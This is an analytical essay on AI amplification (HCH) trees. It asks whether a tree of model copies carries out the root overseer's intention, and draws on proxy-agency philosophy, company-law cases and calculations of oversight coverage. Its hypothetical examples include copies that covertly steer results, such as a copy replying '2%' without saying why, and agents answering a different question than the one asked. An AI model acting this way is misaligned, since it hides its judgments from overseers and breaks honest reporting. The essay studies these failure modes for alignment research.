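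Alternatively, the defender could say that the copies have no aims that could conflict. In the same discussion, Shah said that some AI systems are so weak that one can't talk coherently about their motivation, and he thought this was probably true of all systems based on deep learning. He was talking about the systems of the time, so anyone who wants to use the point today has to argue it afresh for whatever model is answering the subcalls. If the copies are mere calculators, then the root is the only agent, but the tree as a whole still isn't doing what the root is trying to do. Two pocket calculators with different rates typed into them would have produced the same bad drainage plan.

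### "HCH is not a tool"

In the cases so far, a tree goes wrong because some part of it has the wrong aim or because its parts don't fit together. A third rival to the delegation view, from a reader's comment on a philosophy paper about HCH, holds that a tree can go wrong even when every copy has exactly the right values. The paper describes HCH as a trustworthy tool that seriously tries to solve the problem it receives, returns an answer and halts. It also argues that if the human whom HCH imitates wouldn't deliberately mislead us, HCH won't either.

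The commenter objected that "HCH is not a tool". The human is an agent, and so is HCH. Since every copy in the tree is that same human with access to HCH, the claim covers each copy as well as the tree as a whole. (The paper comes close to granting this. One of its main worries is that a copy might meet an argument that changed its goals and then set about deceiving the copies above it, which is not a worry people have about tools.)

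In the commenter's view, an HCH that works as intended will lie, manipulate and leave questions unanswered exactly when the human would do so with the same vast resources. We can't infer when that would be from what the human does now. Someone who wouldn't do something today might do it with a trillion dollars, because goals depend on what a person can achieve, even if their values stay the same. At most, we can hope that HCH shares the human's values.

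In the commenter's deliberately contrived example, the human knows that outputting "42" will save the world and that any other output will doom it. If someone asks HCH for the capital of France, the human would output "42", so HCH does too. HCH fails at its task because it has the values we wanted it to have, and nobody who cares about people would want it to answer "Paris" and let the world end.

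In a more ordinary case, someone asks the wrong question. Suppose answering the best question HCH can think of would improve the world a thousand times as much as answering ours. A system that cares about improving the world will answer the better question. The commenter doubts it would get to ours as well, because a hundred thousand other questions would probably come first.

This could happen on a small scale in the flood tree. Suppose the third-level copy learns from its question that the rate is for comparing flood defences. The copy thinks 5% is the usual figure for a town's accounts, but it also sees that 5% would probably rule out the sea wall, and it worries about the families in the low-lying streets. So it replies "2%" without saying why, and the root then recommends the wall. The copy has not been fully honest with its caller, out of concern for the same people the root wants to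 protect.

This damages the strong claim, because the copy steered the result without the root's knowledge. Its effect on the weak claim depends on what the root's goal was. If the goal was only the good of the town, the copy served it in its own way. But the root presumably also intended to give the council an honest comparison, and the copy overrode that. Shared values were some of the best evidence for the weak claim. They make it likely that a copy will care about what the root cares about, but it may still not do what the root asked.

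In the "42" example, the top-level human gives the strange output, so the delegation view can still be entirely correct. The tree does what the root intends, even though the user who wanted to know the capital of France gets no answer. The example shows that the root's intention can differ from the user's. Applying it further down the tree, to show that a copy's intention can differ from its caller's, requires assuming that every copy is the same sort of agent as the root.

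*Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* develops a similar argument for *debate*, a scheme in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. In its example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice says 4. Bob ignores the sum, describes a practical way to make human extinction less likely, and argues convincingly that his winning would be best for the world. The judge is told to pick the better answer to the question, but a judge who cares about consequences may pick Bob. One reader objected that the judge could use Bob's proposal and still mark "4" as correct. But the judge's choice is also a training signal, and a vote for Bob teaches the system to offer more proposals like his. The essay concludes that such systems output text, and that we only hope the text will answer the question.

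Its author is at least 99% sure that this is an issue for perfect debaters and judges who care about consequences, but only 70% sure that there is no trivial fix and that we can't safely ignore it. It is unclear how soon the problem would appear in practice, since that depends on the judge and on how capable the debaters are. The same levels of confidence seem fair for trees. Staff in real offices mostly answer the question in front of them, even when they can think of a more important one. The argument depends on a copy seeing a great deal to gain by doing something other than answering its question.

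Narrow questions give the root some protection against well-meant disobedience. A copy that knows only that someone needs a discount rate can't tell which answer would get a sea wall built. The essay predicts less trouble from debates in which each judge sees only a small piece for a similar reason: the judge would see the conclusion "break the rules" without the argument for it. But the same narrowness kept the council's letter from the copy that chose 5%. If the root tells its copies more about the purpose of a question, they can serve that purpose better, but they can also decide that they know better than the root.

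### The obedient assistant

The delegation view's best reply is that nobody plans to amplify a free human. Perhaps the copies will be meek assistants that work on whatever question they receive, even a badly chosen one. The philosophy paper's author argued that HCH would be a first research assistant that people would use to help design a more ambitious system, and that for this job it is fine if HCH obediently answers questions that aren't the best ones to ask. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* makes the same allowance, noting that we shouldn't picture HCH as having humans in the box. Amplification would start from a corrigible assistant, and arguments from human motives may not apply to it.

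The commenter agreed that a meek assistant would be fine but had seen no argument that amplification would produce one. The usual reason for trusting HCH is that it imitates a human we trust. A meek version would not imitate that human in cases where the human would refuse the task, so its defenders need some other reason to trust it in those cases, and the commenter didn't know of one.

Screening the answers and rejecting any that don't address the question wouldn't be enough either. A human who believes that only "42" can save the world, and who isn't allowed to say it, will look for another way to convey the message, because screening changes which methods work but not the human's motives. Screening would do even less in the flood tree, where "2%" would pass because it is a good answer to a question about discount rates.

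If someone does manage to train obedient copies, the weak claim will be much safer, because each copy will be disposed to put its caller's question ahead of its own ideas about what would be best. A copy that can do this is still an agent, much like a civil servant who carries out a policy she disagrees with. The root's good intentions would reach the bottom of the tree because every copy was willing to pass them on.

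There may not be a single agent at the top, either. The commenter observed that once people build these systems, "H" will almost certainly stand for a group of researchers with software and ways to consult outsiders. The paper's author agreed, and thought that a group with bylaws and good tools might be harder to lead astray than one person. That may be so, but a group can also be incoherent. If one researcher favours concrete and another favours thrift, someone who says that the tree's intention is the root's still has to say what the root's intention is.

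## Whose intention counts when a delegate uses discretion

Even an obedient delegate has to make choices. A civil servant who wants only to carry out the minister's policy will meet cases the policy doesn't mention, and a meek copy asked "which discount rate should we use?" still has to pick a number. If it picks 5% because it thinks that is what its caller needs, nobody in the tree has disobeyed, but it isn't obvious whose intention the choice of 5% reflects. Philosophers and judges have faced the same problem with human delegates, and their answers support the delegation view less than one might expect.

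### Speaking for a group

In *proxy agency*, what one person does counts as somebody else's having done something. A company files for bankruptcy, for instance, when its lawyers file the papers. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, starts from the simplest case he can find, a group whose members all agree on a spokesperson and on the message she is to deliver. Her speaking becomes the group's announcement in four steps:

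1. The group authorises her and the message. Without this, nothing she says can commit the group.
2. The audience accepts the arrangement too. Ludwig says that the spokesperson has a *status role*. Just as a piece of paper can serve as a $20 bill only because people accept it as one, she can speak for the group only because both sides accept that she does.
3. She delivers the message in circumstances where the audience can tell that she is speaking as the spokesperson.
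4. Her words then count as the group's announcement, and the group has committed itself to act on them.

On this account, the group is the agent of the announcement, and the spokesperson is the agent only of its last step, the speaking. The group's intention also covers the result, because its members shared an intention to announce exactly that message. A defender of the delegation view could say the same of a copy that works out 300 × 5019.

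Ludwig then considers a proxy who has discretion. Suppose he grants someone a power of attorney over his investments and lets her use her own judgment. When she buys shares in his name, he counts as buying them. He is intentionally handling his investments through her, but he does not intentionally buy those particular shares. Similarly, if a club lets its president hire the office staff and the president picks John Smith and Mary Jones, the club has hired them. The members intended to hire staff, but only the president intended to hire those two.

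So when a proxy has discretion, the whole act can count as the principal's even if the principal intended only its outline. In the flood tree, the root intentionally had the projects compared, but it did not intentionally have them compared at 5%. Ludwig's argument is a serious problem for the strong claim because it applies even if the root has perfect command of its copies.

Ludwig allows proxies to appoint further proxies, as a legislature does when it lets committees decide which bills it will vote on. The people at the start of this longer chain remain agents of what the last proxy does, but they still mostly don't do it intentionally under the description the proxy has in mind.

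Some acts don't count as the principal's at all when a delegate performs them. Ludwig points out that you can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it, and that citizens who elect legislators don't thereby vote on legislation. "Choose" may be a verb of this kind. If you ask a friend to pick a restaurant, you have arranged for a choice and will eat wherever the friend decides, but it would be odd to say that you chose the restaurant.

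### An author who is not the only agent

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, builds on Ludwig and says that proxies are autonomous agents, not mere instruments. He prefers to say that a principal acts "through" a proxy rather than "by means of" one. "By means of" would suit a map, which helps someone find a house but makes no decisions.

In his account, a proxy action consists of two events, authorisation and execution. A different agent performs each one intentionally, usually for a different reason. A company may have a spokesperson make an announcement because a professional will do it better than the shareholders would. The spokesperson makes it because she has accepted the role and the obligation that comes with it.

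Even so, Garcia-Godinez calls the principal the *author* of what the proxy does, as long as the proxy stays within the power it received. Defenders of the delegation view could reasonably fall back on the claim that the root is the author of the tree's advice without being the only agent in the tree.

Being the author of an action doesn't mean having intended it, though. Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, Garcia-Godinez holds that an action is intentional only under a description that connects it with the agent's reasons. Suppose a company authorises someone to announce a new policy without specifying the words, and she uses derogatory language. The company has announced the policy, but the wording may not be attributable to it. In the flood tree, the description "advising the council on the better project" connects the action with the root's reasons, while "ruling out the wall by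 discounting at 5%" connects it only with reasons that copies further down had.

Authorship also has limits, because a principal can authorise only what it could legitimately do itself. Someone who doesn't own a house, for example, can't authorise an agent to sell it. It is doubtful that the planning engineer at the root has the authority to decide how much the town should give up for people who will live there in thirty years. If that decision belongs to the council, she couldn't delegate it to a copy of herself.

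The philosopher Grace Paterson adds another condition. As Altner and Rachar (2024) report in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on group agency, she thinks a principal is responsible for a proxy's action as if it were her own when the proxy has authority to act for her and the action is coherent from her perspective. A rate of 5% is coherent from the perspective of an engineer thinking about borrowing costs, but much less so if the council has asked her in its letter to be fair to the next generation. So the same reply from the same copy might count as the root's act in one town but not in another.

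### Taking over someone else's intention

On these accounts, the proxy still has an intention of its own. A more promising way to support the strong claim is the idea that a person who follows an instruction adopts the intention of the person who gave it.

Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, defends this idea for directives, such as orders and instructions. In his example, a colleague phones and asks him to find a document in their shared office. He doesn't know where it is, so she tells him to try the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf and finally her desk, where he finds it. Story thinks that in typical cases like this, the colleague communicates an intention for him, and he adopts it without deliberating afresh about what to do. His search then expresses her agency as well as his own. This account is simpler than the one that, according to Story,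 most philosophers who write about directives give. They treat directives as tools for giving people reasons, which suggests that he should weigh each instruction before acting on it.

This seems a fair description of how people look for things over the phone. It also supports the delegation view in a way the proxy accounts did not, since Story opens the filing cabinet with an intention that his colleague formed. He says, however, that the two of them searched jointly and that their agency became intertwined, not that she was the only agent.

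A person can adopt an intention only if someone already has it. If the colleague had said "find that document" and hung up, Story could still have adopted her intention to find it, but he would have had to decide for himself where to look first. The question that reached the third-level copy was like this shorter call. Its caller intended to get a usable rate, and the copy could adopt that intention. But nobody above the copy intended to use 5%, so it had to deliberate to choose that number, and Story's account is about people who comply without deliberating.

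The idea is more useful to the weak claim, because it explains how a copy could pursue an end that isn't originally its own. But a copy takes over its immediate caller's intention, which may differ from the root's below the first level. The disobedient copy that replied "2%" to protect the families in the low-lying streets deliberated for itself, so its reply doesn't express an intention it took over from its caller.

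### A plan or only a goal

The longer phone call gave Story a plan, and the shorter one would have given him only a goal. Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studied cooperation between people and software agents, made this difference precise. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), treat a delegated task as a pair:

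τ = (α, g)

Here α is an action and g is the state of the world it should bring about. In *close delegation*, the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor only to execute it. In *open delegation*, the client specifies it incompletely, perhaps by naming only g, and the contractor has to work out the rest. Most tasks fall between these extremes. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that a contractor has discretion about τ whenever the client delegates some decision about τ.

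They argue that delegation to an autonomous agent always has to be somewhat open, since the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. They add that clients often delegate because they lack the knowledge or skill to specify the task. In amplification, the root is normally in this position. A root that could specify every step of the flood analysis would need its copies only to save time, so the strong claim is least plausible for the large tasks that amplification is meant to handle.

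Falcone and Castelfranchi define close and open delegation by what the client or the contractor believes, so client and contractor can disagree about the same task. When the root asks which project has the greatest net value, it may think it is asking for a sum, while a copy three levels down finds that the sum requires a value judgment. Ludwig's investor knew she was leaving decisions to someone else, so she at least intended that someone should make them. A root that mistakes an open question for a closed one doesn't intend that anyone should make the value judgment.

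When a client delegates parts of a plan and leaves them open, the resulting plan can be one that "nobody knows fully", though each part is known to at least one agent. In the flood tree, the third-level copy had the rate, its caller had the present value of the benefits, and the first-level copy had the costs. Combining these figures would not have shown that the advice would reverse at a rate of about 2.8%. That required repeating the calculation at another rate, which no copy had a reason to do.

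How a contractor uses its discretion matters as well. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several levels of help, four of which are easy to imagine as replies to the question about the discount rate:

| Kind of help | What the contractor does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client delegated | "5%." |
| Overhelp | More than the client delegated, within the same plan | "5%, but a lower rate would favour long-lasting projects, so tell your caller which one you used." |
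| Critical help | Achieves what the client wanted by a different plan | "Don't use a single rate. Do the calculation at both 2% and 5%." |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest that the client overlooked, in place of the task | "Before you use any rate, ask the council what it owes to people thirty years from now." |

The literal reply is the most obedient and the only one that leaves the root entirely uninformed. But Falcone and Castelfranchi warn that more intelligent and autonomous agents are less passively obedient and more likely to deliver something the client didn't expect. They deliberately exclude contractors that pursue their own goals, so all the discretion in their model serves the client, and the weak claim is true by assumption.

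### The directing mind of a company

English company law is the closest legal parallel to a tree because it has to attribute states of mind to something made up of many people. The tree corresponds to the company, the root roughly to its board, and the subcalls to everyone working below the board.

The leading phrase comes from the House of Lords' *Lennard's Carrying Co. v. Asiatic Petroleum* (1915). In 1911, the steamship *Edward Dawson*, which had defective boilers, was carrying benzine when she lost power in a gale, ran aground and caught fire. A statute excused a shipowner from paying for cargo that burned without his "actual fault or privity", meaning that he was neither to blame for the loss nor knowingly a party to what caused it. But the owner was a company. A second company managed the ship, and John Lennard, a director of both, actively ran her.

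Viscount Haldane reasoned that a corporation is an abstraction with no mind or body, so a court has to look for its will in a real person who is its "directing mind and will". He allowed that this person might be the board itself, or someone to whom the company's constitution gave authority alongside the board. Lennard never gave evidence and nobody produced the company's constitution, so the Lords didn't establish exactly what position he held. They still held the company liable, because it had the burden of proving that the loss wasn't its fault and failed to do so.

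In *Bolton v Graham* (1956), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a company that owned premises intended to occupy them itself, which would allow it to refuse its tenant a new lease. Lord Denning compared a company to a human body. He said some of its people are only hands that do the work, while others are the brain, and the state of mind of those others is the company's. The directors met only once a year and left the business to its managers, and the court took the managers' intention to be the company's.

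The court found the intention in the managers who were running the business, one level below the directors. This is awkward for the delegation view, because if an organisation's intention were always that of the people at the top, the court should have asked what the directors intended and treated the managers as their instruments. A supporter of the view could answer that the managers were the real root and the directors a formality. But then the diagram of a tree isn't enough to identify its root, and one has to find out who is actually making the decisions.

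### The manager of one supermarket

Later judges had to decide how far down a company's hierarchy a court may look for the company's intention. In September 1969, a poster in the window of a Tesco supermarket in Northwich offered Radiant washing powder at 2s. 11d., a shilling below the usual price. The evening before the offence, an assistant, Miss Rogers, found that the cheap packs had run out. She filled the shelf with regular-price packs and told nobody. The manager, Mr Clement, wrote "All special offers O.K." in his record book without checking the shelf. A pensioner then paid 3s. 11d. and complained. The magistrates found that if Clement had known the cheap packs were gone, he would have taken down the poster or cut the price.

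The flood tree failed in much the same way. Someone at the bottom made a choice that seemed sensible at that level, and the report sent up the tree didn't include it.

The magistrates convicted Tesco. The company appealed, arguing that the fault was Clement's and that it had itself taken all reasonable care. Three layers of supervisors separated Clement from the board, but the prosecution argued that he was "king" in his own shop and acted in the managing director's place. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971, reported 1972), the House of Lords ruled for the company.

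Lord Reid explained that some people act *as* the company, and their minds are its mind. They are normally the board, the managing director and perhaps other senior officers. Their subordinates carry out orders, and "it can make no difference that they are given some measure of discretion". But a board can also give a delegate "full discretion to act independently of instructions from them", and that delegate then acts as the company within the scope of the delegation. Viscount Dilhorne applied a similar test in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass*, looking for a person in actual control of all or part of the company's operations who was not under anyone else's orders about how to do the job.

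In Lord Reid's scheme, then, a delegate's mind counts as the company's mind in his area of business only if he has enough discretion. Whether or not he has enough, the strong claim gets no support, because the board never comes to intend something it didn't consider. When the delegate has full discretion, the company's intention is the one he formed. When he has only a little, his choice isn't the company's own, but Lord Reid doesn't attribute it to the board either.

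The case is limited as evidence about intention, because nobody had to prove that anyone meant to mislead a customer, and the appeal depended on whether Tesco had taken reasonable care. Lord Reid also admitted that the line between the two kinds of delegate might not always be easy to draw.

### Attribution for a purpose

The most important later case is the Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. Koo and Ng, investment managers at Meridian, took part in what the Privy Council described as an attempt to gain control of a cash-rich listed company and use its assets. As a result, Meridian acquired a stake large enough to require disclosure if Meridian knew about it. Koo knew, but the board did not.

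In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v The Securities Commission Co*, Lord Hoffmann said there is no such thing as "the company as such", only rules for counting somebody's act or knowledge as the company's. He said the right rule depends on the purpose of the law a court is applying. For a duty to disclose shareholdings, he counted the knowledge of the person who had acquired the shares with the company's authority. Otherwise a board could avoid the duty by paying as little attention as possible to its investment managers. He added that this rule wouldn't work for every law. A company isn't necessarily guilty of manslaughter when an employee with authority to drive a lorry kills someone by driving recklessly. According to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), *Meridian* displaced Haldane's phrase about the directing mind from its canonical status.

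Parliament has since changed by statute when an organisation is liable for a manager's crime. Under section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, an organisation commits a listed economic crime if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in running them. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced by the government in 2025, included a clause extending this rule to all criminal offences.

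A senior manager in this sense may have much less independence than Lord Reid required. But the section makes the organisation guilty as well as the manager, so it doesn't need to claim that the manager's mind is the company's. When the section came into force, many more managers could make their employers guilty, though nobody's intentions had changed.

### Who chose 5%

Taken together, the philosophical accounts suggest a test for any choice that affects what a tree does:

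- **The caller made the choice in its question.** The caller intended it, and the copy only carried it out.
- **The caller knowingly left the choice to the copy.** The caller intended that someone should make the choice, and the copy intended the particular option. The result can still be the caller's act, provided that the caller had the power to delegate the choice and the option makes sense given the caller's purposes.
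- **The caller didn't know there was a choice.** The caller intended only the purpose that the question was meant to serve, and the particular option was the copy's.

In the flood tree, the second- and third-level copies intended to discount the benefits at 5%, but the root did not. The second-level copy knowingly left the choice of rate to the third-level copy by asking which one to use, and it came to intend 5% itself when it read the reply and used the figure. The first-level copy asked only what the benefits were worth today. It may have realised that someone would have to pick a rate, but it never learned which one. The root asked about net value and may not have realised that a rate was needed.

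The strong claim fails for this choice. The root could have avoided the problem by writing "at a rate of 2%" into its question, or by asking which rate to use and reading the answer. We would need evidence about particular trees to know how often real trees leave such choices open.

The test is less informative about the weak claim, because it gives the same result whether the third-level copy was guessing at the town's wishes or acting on its own preference for people alive today. The law doesn't help distinguish these cases either. The law report for *Meridian* lists, among the questions in the case, whether it mattered that someone wanted the employer not to know about the purchase. Koo's knowledge still counted as the company's. A court can attribute a disloyal employee's state of mind to his employer when the law's purpose requires it, but the question about the copy is whether it was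 loyal.

The legal cases would also lead to different conclusions about the copy's position. The copy was free to choose the rate, which makes it look like Lord Reid's delegate with full discretion. But it controlled no part of the tree's operations, and its caller could have ignored it, so Lord Reid would more likely have called it a subordinate with some measure of discretion. Lord Hoffmann's approach starts from the purpose of asking whose intention counts. Here the purpose is to find out whether the advice serves the council's wishes, so the mind that matters is the one that made the value judgment, whatever its rank. *Meridian* seems the better guide because, if only the root's state of mind counted, an engineer could make her tree look better aligned by reading less of it.

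### Why a subcall is not a company officer

Courts attribute states of mind to companies so that they can apply the law to them. Haldane's argument in *Lennard's Carrying* depends on this. He said that if Lennard was the directing mind, his action must have been the company's own, unless a corporation is not to be liable at all. If courts refused to attribute a mind to any company, every corporate shipowner would escape liability. Nobody has this reason to find an intention in a tree. The tree that produced the bad drainage plan may have had no single attitude to the future, but someone who used the courts' method would attribute one to it anyway.

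A court can use the burden of proof to decide a case when facts are missing, as happened in Lennard's case, but an engineer can't use it to find out what a copy was trying to do.

The other difference is that a subcall has not accepted an office. Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez both require a proxy to accept the role. Ludwig contrasts such roles with that of a prisoner of war, whose captors assign him a status whether or not he agrees. He also denies that a court-appointed guardian is a child's proxy, because the child never authorised the guardian. A copy is given a question to answer, and nobody asks whether it accepts the role. One could reply that if Hugh agreed to let people imitate him for this purpose, an exact copy of Hugh would remember agreeing. That reply might work for HCH, but it is hard to see what would count as acceptance by a simpler model that has only learned to answer questions.

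The council hasn't accepted the arrangement either. Ludwig's spokesperson can commit her group only because the audience knows her role, but the council has never heard of the third-level copy. That copy reports its "5%" to the copy above it, not to the council, so the figure is closer to an adviser's opinion than to a proxy's act.

The result about intention doesn't depend on any of these formalities. An investor who doesn't know which shares her broker bought this morning didn't intend to buy those particular shares, whether or not the two of them ever signed anything.

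## How much of the tree's judgment the root directs or sees

The root overseer knows about a choice made in its tree only if its own questions raised the choice or the answers it reads mention it. We can estimate how many choices that covers for a tree of a given shape, and in a deep tree it covers very few.

### What a subcall has to decide

Some of a subcall's judgments are about facts, such as what interest rate the town pays or how high the river rose in its worst flood. The root can't settle these in advance because it doesn't know the answers, but it has little need to. These questions have right answers, and a copy that gets one wrong has made a mistake without putting its own aims into the advice. At most, the root might name the source to use or say how sure the copy should be.

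Other judgments are about what the question means. The root asked for the defence with the greatest net value but didn't say to whom. A sea wall might push water onto farms along the coast, and some copy has to decide whether the farmers count. The root can define its terms in advance, but only if it notices that they need defining. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai points out that someone with a shallow understanding of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous. Such an overseer reads the request too literally without realising it.

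Choosing a discount rate is a value judgment about how to weigh the interests of people now against those of people in thirty years. A root that anticipates this choice can easily settle it by writing "use 2%". But many trade-offs only emerge when the details are worked out. For example, the root can't decide how many gardens a wall may take until someone has drawn the wall.

Every copy also has to choose what to report, as the second-level copy did when it sent up 92.2 and 23.1 but left out the rate. The root can make a rule ("list your assumptions"), but a copy still has to decide what counts as an assumption and which ones to include. Stuart Armstrong, another critic of amplification, argues in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that giving someone accurate and informative summaries is not a clearly defined task, since true statements can still mislead. This is the riskiest judgment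 for a root to leave open, because it determines whether the root learns how a copy settled a fact, a meaning or a trade-off.

Even a sensible-looking question can direct a copy badly. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a caller that asks one copy "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks another copy which behaviour is best according to those values. The second copy receives the description as if it were the goal itself, so it has no reason to leave the user room to correct it. In the discussion of Dai's post, Christiano recommended asking what to do *given that* this is the caller's best guess about the user's values. That wording makes it clear to the copy that there is a person whose wishes the description may have got wrong. Christiano concluded that the human has to be sensible and also understand which kinds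 of optimisation take control away from the user.

### Four answers out of 340

Suppose every call makes b subcalls, down to a depth of d. The total number of subcalls is

b + b² + … + bᵈ = b(bᵈ − 1) / (b − 1)

The root reads the b answers that its own subcalls return, so the share of subcalls whose answers it reads is

(b − 1) / (bᵈ − 1)

In the town's tree, b and d are both 4, and the root reads 4 answers out of 340, or 1.2%. At a depth of eight, the root still reads 4 answers, but out of 87,380, or about 0.005%. The root directs the same fraction of the work in its own words, because it writes only the questions for its own subcalls.

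Asking more questions doesn't increase the share of answers the root reads if the copies also ask more. With ten subcalls per call and a depth of four, the root reads ten of the tree's 11,110 answers, or 0.09%.

These percentages count all answers equally, but some answers matter more than others. Most subcalls at the bottom of a tree may be sums or simple lookups, while the few answers the root reads draw on everything below them. A defender of the delegation view can fairly say that the root may therefore still know what matters. But the judgments that matter don't all happen near the top. If just one subcall in twenty requires weighing values, the town's tree contains 17 such judgments and the deeper tree about 4,400. The root can know about most of these only if other copies tell it.

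### An assumption three levels down

The third-level copy's choice of a 5% discount rate could have reached the root only if three successive answers reported it. The third-level copy reported the rate to the second level, but the second-level copy didn't report it to the first. Suppose each answer mentions such an assumption with probability p, independently of the others. An assumption from depth k then reaches the root with probability pᵏ. For the discount rate, at depth 3, that is 73% if p is 0.9 and 12.5% if p is 0.5.

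With four subcalls per call, the figures for assumptions made at the bottom of the tree are:

| Depth of tree | Subcalls | Share the root reads | Assumption reaches root (p = 0.9) | Assumption reaches root (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 20 | 20% | 81% | 25% |
| 3 | 84 | 4.8% | 73% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 340 | 1.2% | 66% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 87,380 | 0.005% | 43% | 0.4% |

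The root learns of many more assumptions through reports than by reading answers directly, as long as the copies are conscientious. Even in a tree of depth eight, if each copy mentions 90% of assumptions, the root would learn of roughly 43% of those made at the bottom, although it reads almost none of the answers there. To learn of roughly 95%, it would need copies that mention 99.4%.

Independence is doubtful, though, because copies of one model behave similarly. In an extreme case, nine models out of ten always pass assumptions on and the tenth never does. A tree built from copies of one of these models, picked at random, has a 90% chance of delivering an assumption to the root from any depth. This is better than 73%, but when such a tree fails, none of its assumptions reach the root, which may well conclude that there weren't any.

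The root delegated the work because it couldn't do it all itself, and it also couldn't read everything if every copy reported in full. If each subcall in the town's tree makes one assumption, and every answer lists its own assumption and all those below it, each of the four answers that the root reads will list 85 assumptions. In the tree of depth eight, each will list 21,845.

A more practical rule would have copies report only assumptions that could change the result, but they may be unable to follow it. In the flood case, no copy had both the rate and the costs, so none could tell that the rate would decide the outcome.

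*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's proposals that he endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, gives an example of a purpose being lost in the same way. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of aligned agents proposes increasing the number of views. Another group pursues that subgoal competently but without understanding its purpose, and counts every view three times. The guide also concedes that when well-meaning assistants delegate oversight down a chain, the assistant a hundred layers down will by default have an extremely distorted version of what the person at the top cares about.

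Its remedy is to train assistants to be very cautious about whether they are really helping, so that they check with their overseer whenever they are unsure what the overseer would approve of. This would help a copy that was unsure whether to use 2% or 5%, but not one that looked up the town's borrowing rate and had no doubt about using it. The questions also need to be rare. If one subcall in a hundred consulted the root, the town's root would get three or four questions, but the root of the deeper tree would get almost 900. The guide proposes that other assistants answer the questions they are confident about. The root would then get fewer questions, but one copy could settle another's doubt without the root learning of the doubt or the answer.

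### How much an overseer should read

There is also a case for making the root read very little, although so far it has seemed that it should read as much as it can. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders describes two pictures of the overseer that he found in the discussion of Christiano's work, and calls them high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight.

A *high-bandwidth* overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day to handle a request. They read as much of the input as they can in that time and can see the results of any task they delegate. The main requirement is that they try to be helpful. The town's engineer fits this description. Saunders's main doubt about such overseers is whether they can break hard tasks into pieces small enough to handle in that time. Saunders says Ought's experiments were investigating whether you could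 solve a maths textbook problem by delegating to people who don't understand the material and who get fifteen minutes each with the book.

A *low-bandwidth* overseer may only process questions and subcall replies that belong to a finite set of inputs fixed in advance. It can pass longer material on to other copies without looking at it. Christiano feels pretty safe relying on a set of 10⁸ inputs, feels pretty unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰, and doesn't know where in between it becomes unsafe. Saunders calculates that the smaller set corresponds to about 10 words of typical English and the larger to about 38.

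The narrow view is a security measure. Christiano uses *attack* for any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that it should sabotage the group. Adding copies doesn't protect against attacks, because an argument that persuades one copy of a person will persuade ten. But if every attack has at least a certain complexity, and each copy sees only messages simpler than that, no copy will encounter an attack.

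A small set of inputs is also easier to test. One person generating a query every thirty seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people about two million. Christiano suspects a little deliberate selection would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. He therefore thinks it would be easy to test whether a hundred million random queries contain an attack.

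The argument only works if each subquestion is simpler than the question it came from. Christiano measures the complexity of a query by how unlikely it is to come up in a certain random process, which half the time picks a query and then one of its subquestions. A subquestion that could have come from many different questions is more likely to come up, and so counts as simpler. If each question has N subquestions, the condition is that nobody who sees a subquestion could guess its parent with a probability above 1/(2N). With 16 subquestions, this is 1 in 32, so each one has to throw out about five bits of information about its parent. With four, as in the town's tree, it would be 1 in 8, or three bits. (Christiano says that the real requirement is milder than this, and that his measure of complexity can't be the right one.)

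This kind of safety is awkward for the delegation view because it requires subquestions to contain less information about where they came from, including the root's purpose. A copy that receives the question "which discount rate should we use?" counts as safer if the question could equally have come from a pension fund or a school with a leaking roof. But then the copy could not know that this council wants to be fair to its next generation.

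Saunders notes that with high-bandwidth overseers, if something corrupts one copy, the corruption could easily spread to others, and that the risk grows with the number of copies. According to one comment on Dai's post, overseers who see more could be competent but might start optimising for bad outcomes, while very restricted ones could avoid that but might not be competent enough to be useful. The commenter wasn't sure whether anything in between would be both safe and competent enough.

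### Whether ten words can hold a purpose

If the number of possible inputs is finite, one could ask the human in advance how they would respond to each and record the responses in a table. Saunders observes that the table could then replace the human. Anyone who doubts that an amplified lookup table could do some task should therefore doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it. Nobody would fill in the table by hand, since 10⁸ entries at thirty seconds each would take one person about 400 working years. But if the table and the human give the same responses, whatever sits at the top of the tree may be a table, so it is hard to call it the tree's only real agent.

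The defender's best answer is that an intention can be very short. An executor can intend to carry out a will she hasn't opened. Her intention is *de dicto*, meaning that she intends to follow the will's instructions, whatever they are. A low-bandwidth root could similarly have the aim "give the council whatever kind of advice the letter asks for" and pass it on with a pointer to the letter. That roughly fits into the smaller set's ten words or so.

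But the executor will also react to what she finds. If the will leaves the house to someone who has died, she will look for the next heir. Having an intention includes being ready to revise one's plans, and a root that never opens the letter can revise them only in response to the short messages it receives. If its responses come from a table, whoever filled in the table settled all those revisions before the council wrote. Saunders accepts this consequence, saying that low-bandwidth amplification is better described as humans working out how to reason explicitly, and an AI then learning from that reasoning, than as an AI learning to reason from humans.

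A comment on Dai's post makes the same point, that if the people in the tree can't use their ordinary understanding of other people, they are "human transistors" carrying out somebody's algorithm, which might as well run on a computer. The reply was that amplification could turn a working but impractically slow algorithm into a competitive one, and that even a human restricted to small inputs has more expressive power than hand-written code. These are good reasons to use amplification, but they don't show that the purpose belongs to the root.

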